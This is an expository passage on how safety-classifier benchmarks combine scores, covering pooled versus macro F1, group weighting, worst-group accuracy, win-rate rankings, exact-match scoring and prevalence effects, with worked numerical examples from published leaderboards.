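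Artificial Analysis and GuardBench both average over datasets or groups of them. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) does the same for a commercial detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). On 16 datasets and at one fixed threshold, it reports a pooled F1 of 97.4% and an averaged F1 of 95.7%. At a looser threshold, the two scores are nearly equal, at 98.7% and 98.4%.

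Goehausen and Sousa's averaged score, the "macro F1", leaves out any dataset that contains only attacks or only harmless prompts. Two of the datasets contain only harmless prompts, 1,310 in total or 11% of the whole test, to check whether the detector flags too much. A false alarm on one of these prompts lowers the pooled F1 but doesn't affect the macro F1. Goehausen and Sousa report false alarm rates separately, but a reader who saw only the macro F1 would miss these errors.

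### Two formulas for the same name

Even after choosing the groups, evaluators can compute macro F1 in two ways. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both in published papers:

- **Mean of F1s:** compute F1 for each class, then average.
- **F1 of means:** average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of those two averages.

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of means is never lower than the mean of F1s. The two scores are equal only if precision equals recall in every class, and the gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5. In one of their examples, translated into safety terms, a nearly useless classifier is tested on 100 unsafe items and 10,100 safe ones. It flags all the unsafe items and 10,000 of the safe ones. Its recall is 1 and its precision about 0.01 on the unsafe class, while its recall is about 0.01 and its precision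 1 on the safe class. F1 is 0.02 for each class, so the mean of F1s is 0.02. Mean precision and mean recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of means is 0.505.

Less lopsided classifiers show smaller gaps. In simulations where Opitz and Burst spread the errors evenly over the wrong classes, the gap reached about two points, which is still enough to reorder a close leaderboard. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In another example, biasing a classifier toward one class raises the F1 of means from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the mean of F1s from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of F1s and ask researchers at least to state which formula they use.

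The same inequality applies to an average over groups. In the example with A and B, switching to the F1 of means would raise A from 0.56 to 0.67 and B from 0.55 to 0.66. A leads by about one point when both scores use the same formula. If only A's score used the F1 of means, A would appear to lead by about 12 points, and if only B's did, B would appear to lead by about 10.

Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 text classification contest that had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organizers computed macro F1 from averaged precision and recall. Opitz also read the overview papers of 42 such contests from five years. Only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric, and 73.8% either gave no reason for choosing it or used a phrase like "as is standard".

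### What macro F1 rewards

Researchers often pick macro F1 because they want rare and common classes to count equally. Opitz shows that it does this only loosely. F1 for a class is 2 × correct / (predicted + actual), where "predicted" is how often the classifier outputs the class and "actual" is how often the class occurs. A classifier gets a high macro F1 by being right in every class and predicting each class about as often as it occurs in the test set.

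The score therefore changes with the mix of items, even if the classifier does equally well on each kind. Suppose the tester increases the number of safe prompts in the 20-prompt example from 12 to 24 and the false alarm rate stays at 16.7%. The classifier now produces 4 false positives and 20 true negatives. F1 on the unsafe class falls from 0.824 to 14 / 19 = 0.737, F1 on the safe class rises from 0.870 to 40 / 45 = 0.889, and macro F1 drops from 0.847 to 0.813. Macro recall, the mean of recall on the two classes, stays at (0.875 + 0.833) / 2 = 0.854.

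Opitz checked the common metrics against five properties that people seem to expect of a "macro" score, including this independence from the mix. Macro recall has all five and macro F1 has four, but that doesn't make macro recall the right choice everywhere. The organizers of a 2017 contest on tweet sentiment ranked 37 systems by macro recall. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy, and its recalls on the three classes were between 64% and 70%. The recalls of one of the joint winners ranged from 51% to 88%. Opitz argues that the fifth system could be the better choice for someone unsure what mix of tweets to expect.

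Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024) object to such averages on more basic grounds in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*. One of their axioms is that choosing at random between classifiers should never perform better than the best of them. F1 on a single unsafe class satisfies this axiom, but its macro average over several classes violates it, as does an average over groups.

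For example, suppose two groups have 10 unsafe items each. X catches every unsafe item in group 1 and none in group 2, Y does the opposite, and neither raises a false alarm. Both have an averaged F1 of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A third classifier tosses a coin for each item to decide whether to use X's label or Y's. Its expected catch is 5 of 10 in each group, which gives an F1 of 10 / 15 in both and an average of 0.667. The coin toss therefore has a higher averaged F1 than X or Y, although it catches the same number of items on average. Pooled F1 is 0.667 for all three, and averaged recall is 0.5 for all three. Someone who wants even coverage might be happy to reward the coin toss, but probably few people who publish a macro F1 know that they are doing so.

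Piérard and colleagues also warn against micro averages over classes, except for accuracy. This warning is harder to accept as a general rule, because Opitz proves that micro F1 over classes equals accuracy when each item has one label, so it should rank classifiers just as well.

### F1 in small groups

Averaging F1 has a more practical problem when some groups contain few unsafe items. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, studied this problem in cross-validation, where researchers split their data into parts called folds and test on each in turn. In one example, the four folds held 1,504 texts, of which 15 were positive. A text classifier caught 14 of the positives and raised 19 false alarms, 18 of them in two folds. The mean of the four F1 scores was 69%, F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall was 73%, and F1 computed from the pooled counts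 was 58%.

In another example, the classifier caught 10 of 16 positives and raised no false alarms, but it flagged nothing in one fold, so precision for that fold is undefined (0/0). Mean F1 is 67% if that fold's F1 is counted as zero and 89% if the fold is skipped. Pooled F1 is 77% and doesn't require this choice.

Forman and Scholz then simulated ten-fold tests a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they had set in advance. F1 computed from pooled counts matched the true value almost exactly. The mean of the per-fold F1 scores was too low, because in a small fold a missed positive lowers F1 more than an extra catch raises it. They recommend pooling, and point out that the mean favors classifiers that raise more false alarms because it penalizes folds without any flags.

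Their recommendation to pool results across folds doesn't carry over directly to safety benchmarks. Folds are random slices of the same data, so differences between them are noise. Self-harm and cyberattacks are different subjects, so a classifier's results on them may really differ, and pooling would hide that. But the bias in small groups does carry over, so a leaderboard that averages F1 over many small datasets probably gives some advantage to classifiers that flag freely.

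### A rare and severe harm with 40 items

Pooling is useful when the test set has the same mix as real traffic, because pooled recall then estimates the share of unsafe messages that the classifier will catch. Averaging gives more weight to rare groups, which may barely affect a pooled score. Mo and colleagues call macro F1 "a reliable proxy for tracking performance on rare, critical threats".

We can test both arguments on a hypothetical set of 4,000 unsafe prompts in ten categories. Nine categories are common harms with 440 prompts each, and the tenth, help with making a biological weapon, has 40.

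| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in each common category | 418 of 440 (95%) | 407 of 440 (92.5%) |
| Caught in the rare category | 10 of 40 (25%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Pooled recall | 3,772 / 4,000 = 94.3% | 3,701 / 4,000 = 92.5% |
| Averaged recall | (9 × 95 + 25) / 10 = 88.0% | (9 × 92.5 + 95) / 10 = 92.8% |

Classifier C has the highest pooled score, although it misses three quarters of the requests about biological weapons. The 40 requests in this category are 1% of the unsafe prompts, so a classifier that missed all of them would lose only one point.

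The pooled figures correctly show that C will miss fewer unsafe prompts than D if real traffic has this mix, 228 against 299 in every 4,000. But 30 of C's misses are on biological weapons, the rare category, compared with 2 of D's. Choosing D means 28 fewer misses there and 99 more among the common harms. Pooled recall treats all misses as equally bad, but D is the better choice if a miss on biological weapons is more than about 3.5 times (99 / 28) as bad as an ordinary one, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

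Averaging picks D, but partly by luck. It gives each rare prompt the weight of 440 / 40 = 11 common ones, a ratio that depends entirely on how many prompts of each kind the tester collected. With 400 rare prompts instead of 40, the ratio would be 1.1, although the harm would be just as severe.

Averaging also makes the overall score depend heavily on a small sample. If a classifier catches 32 of the 40 prompts, its recall in the category is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 65% to 90%. If its recall in the other nine categories is 95%, those 40 prompts account for about four fifths of the sampling variance in the averaged score. Catching two more of them would raise pooled recall by a twentieth of a point (2 / 4,000) but the average by half a point (2 / 40 / 10). A difference of two catches can easily be due to chance, and the resulting half point can easily change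 the classifier's place on a leaderboard.

The same worry applies to GuardZoo's rarest category, child abuse. Only 70 texts have it as their sole label, so a 20% test split would contain about 14 of those, plus some with several labels. The category still makes up a fifteenth of the macro score, enough to keep it from being lost in the average, but "reliable" seems too strong a word for a figure based on so few texts.

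For a harm this serious, a buyer would do better to look at the category's own counts. The difference between 10 of 40 and 38 of 40 is far too large to be due to chance, even in such a small sample. It matters more than a lead of 1.8 points in pooled recall or 4.8 points in averaged recall.

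## Which groups are averaged and how much each counts

In the biological weapons example, the weight of a rare harm depended on how many prompts the tester had collected. An average over groups depends just as much on which groups the tester defines. If G groups have equal weight, each counts for 1/G of the score, so a group's weight can't be determined until someone has fixed the list of groups.

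### Copies and splits

When G groups count equally, adding a copy of one raises the weight of its material from 1/G to 2/(G + 1). Artificial Analysis gives each of its three datasets a third of the score. If it added a French translation of XSTest as a fourth dataset, XSTest's prompts would make up half the score instead of a third. Splitting a group also raises its weight. If an evaluator with eight harm categories replaces "hate" with "racism", "sexism" and "homophobia", the weight of hate rises from 1/8 to 3/10. The split wouldn't change a pooled score, because the items are the same.

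The GuardBench leaderboard averages six columns: English prompts, English responses, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The last four are machine translations of the English prompts, according to *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024). Native speakers rated about 100 translated prompts per language more than four out of five on average. Five of the six columns therefore contain the same prompts in different languages, and detecting harmful responses counts for only a sixth of the score.

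This matters a lot for MD-Judge, which does well in English and poorly in other languages. The table compares it with Nvidia's Aegis Defensive. The second and third rows are recomputed from the leaderboard's columns.

| Groups, with equal weight | MD-Judge | Aegis Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| All six columns | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| Prompts (mean of five languages) and responses | (72.0 + 85.9) / 2 = 78.9 | (82.9 + 78.7) / 2 = 80.8 |
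| English prompts and English responses | (86.1 + 85.9) / 2 = 86.0 | (85.0 + 78.7) / 2 = 81.9 |

MD-Judge ranks 11th of 15 on the leaderboard but fifth on the two English columns. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B ranks first in all three versions. The four columns of translations are irrelevant to a product that only handles English, but a buyer in Germany needs to know that MD-Judge's F1 falls from 86 on the English prompts to 68 on the German ones.

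### Groups with only one kind of item

Some datasets contain only unsafe items. A classifier can't raise a false alarm on them, so its precision is always 100% and its F1 depends only on recall, as 2 × recall / (1 + recall). A classifier that catches 60% of the items gets an F1 of 75%. In a dataset with only safe items, F1 is zero if the classifier raises any false alarms and undefined (0/0) if it raises none. Evaluators have to make a special rule for such groups or drop them, as Goehausen and Sousa did in their macro F1.

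Bassani and Sanchez use recall for datasets with only unsafe items and F1 for the rest. Of their 28 English prompt datasets, 19 contain only unsafe items. They report the results without averaging them. An average would be misleading, because a classifier that flagged everything would score 1.00 on each of the 19. On a mixed dataset with prevalence p, its F1 would be 2p / (1 + p), and these scores sum to 5.09 over the other nine datasets. Its average would be (19 + 5.09) / 28 = 0.860, higher than Aegis Defensive at 0.835 and MD-Judge at 0.819, the two models they name as the best on prompts.

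On the nine mixed datasets alone, MD-Judge leads Aegis Defensive by 0.724 to 0.701. MD-Judge's training data includes ToxicChat, one of the nine. Without ToxicChat, Aegis Defensive is ahead again by 0.716 to 0.712, so these datasets don't clearly show which model is better. Bassani and Sanchez themselves warn that a dataset with only unsafe items can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't establish its strengths.

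The same problem arises in tests of classifiers that read the full record of an AI agent's actions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, average F1 over six benchmarks with equal weight. One of them, AgentHazard, has 2,653 unsafe records and no safe ones. Recomputing the average without it changes some of the order:

| Average F1 | Six benchmarks | Without AgentHazard |
|---|---|---|
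| RePolicy-4B | 88.15 | 429.70 / 5 = 85.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.17 | 411.26 / 5 = 82.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.12 | 411.57 / 5 = 82.31 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 79.69 | 390.26 / 5 = 78.05 |
| AgentDoG 1.5-4B | 77.65 | 391.16 / 5 = 78.23 |

The researchers' own model, RePolicy-4B, stays well ahead. Two pairs of models below it swap ranks, but both new leads are too small to mean much. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentHazard can't be used to measure false alarms.

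A cleaner solution is to average recall and the false alarm rate separately, so that no group needs a special rule. An evaluator can average recall over every group that has unsafe items and the false alarm rate over every group that has safe ones.

### Forty languages or ten

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains a much larger reversal. It reports F1 scores on RTP-LX, a benchmark of prompts in 40 languages, separately for ten languages and as one average for the other 30.

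| F1 | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard | NemoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 40 languages | 46.6 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| Average of the ten named languages | 48.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Average of the other 30 | 46.0 | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| English | 50.0 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Lowest of the ten | 46.2 (Italian) | 17.3 (Arabic) | 21.1 (Arabic) |

The second row is recomputed. For NemoGuard, an Nvidia model, the ten scores add up to 637.4, an average of 63.7. The 40-language average is then (10 × 63.7 + 30 × 35.7) / 40 = 42.7. Llama Guard is mediocre in every language, while the other two classifiers are excellent in English, decent in several large European languages and poor in most of the rest.

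NemoGuard is clearly the better choice for an English product, since it scores 95.4 in English and Llama Guard scores 50.0. Anyone who chose by the 40-language average would pick the wrong model.

A global platform that wants to label as many messages correctly as possible should weight languages by traffic. WildGuard and NemoGuard both overtake Llama Guard once the ten named languages carry more than about 40% of the weight, and those languages surely make up more than that share of traffic on most global platforms. Equal weighting gives them only 25% and counts a language with a million speakers as much as English, so it is a poor way to estimate how often a classifier will be right.

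Equal weighting makes more sense for an organization with a duty to every language community, such as a public broadcaster or a regulator. Weighting by traffic would let WildGuard's English score hide its 17.3 in Arabic. But equal weights are a weak safeguard too, because an average of 30 languages can hide one in which the classifier catches almost nothing. A minimum score for each language would fit the duty better, but readers can't check it from the published table, which doesn't list the 30 languages separately. Llama Guard's average of 46.0 on them is not a strong score.

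The choice of weights matters less for a buyer who isn't limited to these three. Qwen3Guard 8B, in the stricter of its two modes, has the best score both over all 40 languages (85.0) and over the ten (88.4). NemoGuard still beats it in English, 95.4 to 92.1.

### Rules that penalize a weak group

In a plain mean, a good score in one group makes up for a bad score in another. Other rules, such as using only the lowest score, allow less of this. Suppose one classifier scores 0.90 and 0.50 on two datasets, and another scores 0.69 on both. The first ranks higher by plain mean (0.70 to 0.69), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (0.69 to 0.50).

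| Rule | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| Geometric mean, √(0.90 × 0.50) | 0.671 | 0.690 |
| Harmonic mean, 2 / (1/0.90 + 1/0.50) | 0.643 | 0.690 |
| Lowest score | 0.500 | 0.690 |

The uneven classifier wins on the plain mean and loses on the other three. All four rules belong to one family, the power mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_G^p) / G)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s_G are the scores of the G groups. With p = 1 this is the plain mean, and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0 and the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. A lower p gives weak groups more influence. For the uneven classifier, a small gain on the weak dataset is worth as much as an equal gain on the strong one under the plain mean, 1.8 times as much under the geometric mean (0.90 / 0.50), and 3.2 times as much under the harmonic mean (the square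 of that ratio).

A harmonic mean gives low scores more influence, which is attractive for safety because catching nearly all hate speech doesn't make up for missing half the messages about suicide. But a dataset can also have low scores because its labels are doubtful or its items are ambiguous. In Bassani and Sanchez's results, no model gets an F1 above 0.342 on DICES 350, a set of 350 conversations from a project on how raters differ in their judgments of safety. A harmonic mean would give this dataset more influence than almost any other.

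HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of guard models, combines several of these rules in three steps:

1. A dataset's score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of safe items that the classifier lets through.
2. A group's score is the harmonic mean of its datasets' scores. A group is a family of related datasets, such as jailbreak tests.
3. The final score is the geometric mean of the group scores.

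This method stops easy datasets from hiding a poor result, as intended, but the final score still depends on how the datasets are grouped. Take four datasets on which a classifier scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50. If the weak one shares a group with one of the others, the group scores are 0.643 and 0.900, and the final score is √(0.643 × 0.900) = 0.761. If the weak one is in a group by itself, the group scores are 0.900 and 0.500, and the final score is 0.671. HiveTrace also cautions that it publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

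Zeros are a further difficulty because a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. In Bassani and Sanchez's comparison, Llama Guard has an F1 of 0.000 on ConvAbuse, one of the eight conversation datasets, which has 853 conversations, about 15% of them unsafe. Llama Guard's plain mean over the eight datasets is 0.42, above the 0.35 of Toxic Chat T5, a much smaller model. Toxic Chat T5 would win on either the geometric or the harmonic mean, however well Llama Guard did on the other seven datasets.

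*CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the guard-model vendor White Circle, multiplies a model's F1 scores together, then penalizes errors and slowness. A perfectly accurate classifier at the slowest acceptable speed scores 0.7. Speed matters to buyers, but including it in the score makes the result hard to interpret, since 0.7 could also mean a fast classifier with mediocre accuracy. White Circle reports that its own two models beat ShieldGemma and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics.

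### The worst group: Jigsaw and CivilComments

Toxicity researchers were arguing about weak groups well before guard models for chatbots existed. Classifiers trained on online comments tended to treat the mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity, so they flagged harmless comments by or about Muslims or gay people. In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public competition on this problem, with a score made of four equal parts. One was the overall AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. The other three were AUCs computed for each of nine identities and combined with a power mean, with p = −5:

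- toxic against harmless comments, all mentioning the identity;
- harmless comments that mention it against toxic ones that don't;
- toxic comments that mention it against harmless ones that don't.

A power mean with an exponent of −5 is only modestly lower than the plain mean when the scores are close together. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.80 for the ninth, the plain mean is 0.933 and the power mean is 0.924, a difference of less than 0.01.

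*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of how well models perform when the mix of data changes, took the competition's comments and replaced the composite score with a stricter one. CivilComments-WILDS has 450,000 comments and eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The comments that mention each identity are divided into toxic and harmless, which makes 16 groups, and a model's score is its accuracy in the worst group. Accuracy is recall in a toxic group and the share of comments not flagged in a harmless group, so the score covers both kinds of error.

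The ranking reversed. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) lists the best results from WILDS for the same small language model, DistilBERT, trained in two ways:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 70.0 |

Group DRO puts extra weight on whichever group the model is currently handling worst. It lowers average accuracy by 2.3 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 14. Later methods made this trade-off look less inevitable. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that its method, Fish, beat the best baseline's worst-group accuracy by 4% on the test set, while the difference in average accuracy between Fish and standard training was within the noise.

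Researchers still use the benchmark. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) scores models on the same 16 groups. In an experiment from *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the model did worst on harmless comments that mention Black identity. It classified 44.0% of them correctly and flagged the other 56% as toxic. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed this.

The worst-group score also depends on which groups are included, because adding a group can lower the minimum but never raise it. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) increased the number of groups from 16 to 72 by adding groups for every pair of identities, such as harmless comments that mention both women and Black people. Every method's score fell, including group DRO's. Worst-group scores are therefore comparable only when the groups are identical.

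A more serious objection is that the lowest group score partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 80% in each of 16 separate groups. If each group has 50 test items, the standard error in a group is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, and the lowest of the 16 results will be about 70% on average. With 1,000 items in each group, it would be about 78%, eight points higher for the same classifier. Small groups make every classifier look worse than it is, and chance strongly affects which one ranks first.

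The wheat-counting part of WILDS shows how unstable accuracy on small groups can be. Between training runs of identically designed models, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 14.4 points on a set of eight photographs and 2.3 points on one set of 50.

For CivilComments, the WILDS researchers tripled the size of the test set and merged small identity groups into larger ones. For a dataset of Amazon reviews, where each reviewer is a group, they used the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which is less sensitive to an unlucky result for one reviewer. For the wheat photographs, they used an average instead of the worst group's result, because some sets of images are harder than others.

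These are reasonable answers, although merging identities can hide the group that needed attention. Noise also doesn't account for large differences. If the groups are large, a 14-point gap in the worst one is far more informative than a two-point gap on average. With only 40 or 50 items per group, the counts are again a better guide than a ranking.

### Win rates and the third entrant

Another way to combine groups is to ignore the size of the scores and count wins. A classifier's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons, over all groups and all other classifiers, in which it has the higher score. When there are no ties, ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by average rank. The main advantage of counting wins is that one dataset with unusually spread-out scores can't dominate the result.

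The main problem is that the order of two classifiers can depend on a third, as in this invented example:

| Recall, % | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 90 | 88 | 70 |
| Violence | 85 | 84 | 60 |
| Fraud | 92 | 91 | 75 |
| Self-harm | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Weapons | 65 | 88 | 75 |
| Plain mean | 80.4 | 88.2 | 72.0 |
| Win rate without R | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% | |
| Win rate with R | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% | 2/10 = 20% |

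Adding R moves Q ahead of P, even though the scores of P and Q haven't changed. R scores below Q in every category but above P on self-harm and weapons. Q therefore gains a win over R in those two categories, while P doesn't. Here the new entrant happens to put the better classifier first, but a different entrant could put the worse one first. A vendor could even improve its strong model's rank by releasing a weak one.

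Adding a model to a real leaderboard can reverse the order of two models already on it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked general language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. On a set of world history questions, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already there, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude fell to fifth, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects tested.

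The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system can avoid every problem of this kind. In a benchmark, the groups or metrics are the voters and the classifiers are the candidates. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule that turns any possible set of rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers P to Q, the overall ranking puts P above Q.
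- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of P and Q depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

Win rate violates the last condition. Deciding each pair of models by majority satisfies it, but may not produce a ranking, because the results can form a cycle. On a set of logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

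Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use only rankings. Plain, harmonic and geometric means use the scores themselves, so adding a classifier can't change the order of two existing ones. But these means assume that scores in different groups are comparable, for example that a point of F1 on ToxicChat counts as much as a point on XSTest. For groups measured with the same metric, this assumption is probably easier to accept than a ranking that can change when someone submits a model. It is much harder to accept for accuracy and speed, which have no common unit.

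The theorem also assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real benchmarks are more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be put in an order where each metric's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it in either direction. This held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. They didn't test guard models, but a similar pattern seems plausible there, with models ordered from permissive to strict and scores on each dataset peaking at a certain level of strictness. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers several voting rules for benchmarks, so evaluators can check whether their winner depends on the rule.

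Counting wins item by item can also favor classifiers that give extreme scores. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compared nine toxicity classifiers on Jigsaw data. For each comment, the winner of a pair was the classifier whose raw score was closer to the correct label. The resulting order had a rank correlation of −0.23 with accuracy. Some classifiers output only 0 or 1, so when they correctly output 1, they beat a rival that output 0.9. Rounding all scores to 0 or 1 raised the correlation to 0.93. The study had no official labels and used the classifiers' majority vote instead, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

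### All or nothing

Some classifiers check a text against several policies at once, such as separate policies on hate, fraud and self-harm. An evaluator can average the accuracy over policies or give credit only when every label is right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses the second, stricter method in its internal test of "multi-policy accuracy". This is why the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score of 46.3% looks so low. The smaller one scores 43.6%, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

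These numbers are consistent with quite accurate individual labels. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a classifier that was 92.6% accurate on each would get all ten right 46% of the time (0.926¹⁰ = 0.46). OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown.

Exact-match accuracy counts a text as correct only if all its labels are correct, so it depends on how errors are spread across texts. Suppose two classifiers each label 100 texts for ten policies and make 100 errors, so both get 90% of labels right. If one makes all its errors on ten texts and the other makes one error on every text, the first scores 90% and the second scores zero.

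OpenAI's simpler tests give a different order. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 with reasoning has a higher F1 than the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model (81.0% versus 79.3%), but it scores lower in the internal test. The two tests use different texts and policies, so the scoring rule may not explain the reversal.

All-or-nothing scoring suits a platform where each policy triggers its own action, such as a ban for fraud and a helpline message for self-harm, because a wrong label leads to a wrong action. It is a poor guide for a chatbot that blocks any message that violates a policy. If a classifier correctly flags a message for fraud but wrongly adds hate, the chatbot still blocks the message as it should, but the score counts the classifier's output as wrong.

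## What each metric rewards

The choice of metric can decide which classifier ranks first, even on a single dataset with no groups to average. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) ranks four standard classifiers on two datasets by ten metrics, and the order changes considerably between metrics.

### Every metric from two rates

A test produces four counts for each classifier, but the test set fixes how many items are unsafe and how many are safe. As Hand and colleagues point out, only two numbers can then vary independently between classifiers. Recall (r) and the false alarm rate (f) are a convenient choice for these two, and together with the prevalence (π) they determine every metric in this section.

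For F1, take a test of N items. The classifier catches πrN unsafe items, misses π(1−r)N and raises (1−π)fN false alarms. Putting these counts into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling N gives

F1 = 2πr / (π + πr + (1−π)f)

The other formulas follow in the same way. In the table, q = πr + (1−π)f is the share of all items that the classifier flags.

| Metric | Formula | Errors it counts | Changes with prevalence |
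|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | πr + (1−π)(1−f) | both, equally | yes |
| Recall | r | misses | no |
| Precision | πr / q | false alarms, relative to catches | yes |
| F1 | 2πr / (π + q) | both | yes |
| F-beta | (1+β²)πr / (β²π + q) | both, with a miss counting β² times | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (r + 1 − f) / 2 | both, as rates | no |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (r − f) × √[π(1−π) / (q(1−q))] | both | yes |

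The table compares two invented classifiers. X catches 90% of unsafe items and flags 40% of safe ones (r = 0.90, f = 0.40). Y catches fewer unsafe items but also flags fewer safe ones (r = 0.70, f = 0.10). Each cell gives X's score, then Y's. F2 is F-beta with β = 2.

| Metric | 10% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 90% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
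| Precision | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.33 / 0.54 | 0.783 / 0.778 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| F2 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| MCC | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 0.38 |

When 90% of items are unsafe, X has a higher F1 than Y, at 0.93 (1.62 / 1.75) compared with 0.82 (1.26 / 1.54). When 10% are unsafe, Y has the higher F1, at 0.54 (0.14 / 0.26) compared with 0.33 (0.18 / 0.55). The ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 49%, although neither classifier's behavior changes. Per 1,000 items, X catches 90 unsafe items and raises 360 false alarms at 10% prevalence, while at 90% it catches 810 and raises 40.

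Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, therefore warns against comparing F-scores from datasets with different prevalence, which she likens to comparing accuracy with balanced accuracy. Averaging F-scores across such datasets raises a similar problem. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over two datasets with 44% unsafe prompts and one, ToxicChat, with about 7%. If X and Y each kept their two rates across all three datasets, Y would lead by 0.02 on each of the first two (0.77 to 0.75) and by 0.21 on ToxicChat (0.46 to 0.25). ToxicChat would account for about 85% of Y's lead in the average, despite having only a third of the weight.

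### How many false alarms a catch is worth

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If unsafe items are rare, a classifier that never flags anything can score well, and on ToxicChat it would get 93%.

Precision doesn't measure misses, and it falls steeply when unsafe items are rare. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

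The relative weight F1 gives to misses and false alarms depends on the classifier's current score. F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of unsafe items plus the number of flagged items, where TP is the number of unsafe items correctly flagged. Catching one more unsafe item while adding k false alarms increases the numerator by 2 and the denominator by 1 + k, so F1 rises whenever k is below (2 − F1) / F1. At an F1 of 0.8, the score rises if each extra catch adds fewer than 1.5 false alarms. At an F1 of 0.4, the limit is four. A weaker classifier can therefore add more false alarms per catch and still raise its F1, which is hard to justify because a false alarm harms users just as much whether the classifier is weak or strong.

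F1 also favors classifiers that flag more. Suppose a test has 100 unsafe and 100 safe items. One classifier misses 20 unsafe items and raises no false alarms, and another misses none and raises 20 false alarms. Both make 20 errors, but the first has an F1 of 160 / 180 = 0.89 and the second has 200 / 220 = 0.91. Ferrer finds this an odd thing to reward. Someone who worries more about misses may welcome it, but using F1 is a roundabout way to express that preference.

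F-beta expresses the relative weight of misses and false alarms more directly, but that weight is β² rather than β, so F2 counts a miss as four false alarms. Ferrer shows that F2 then divides this weighted error by a quantity that grows with the number of flagged items, so it keeps F1's bias toward flagging. Under F2, X is clearly ahead at 50% prevalence, but Y still leads at 10%.

Guards with similar F1 scores can have very different false alarm rates. *Exstill* reports that its own 4-billion-parameter guard comes within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard 4B on each of four overall comparisons. Yet its guard flags 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

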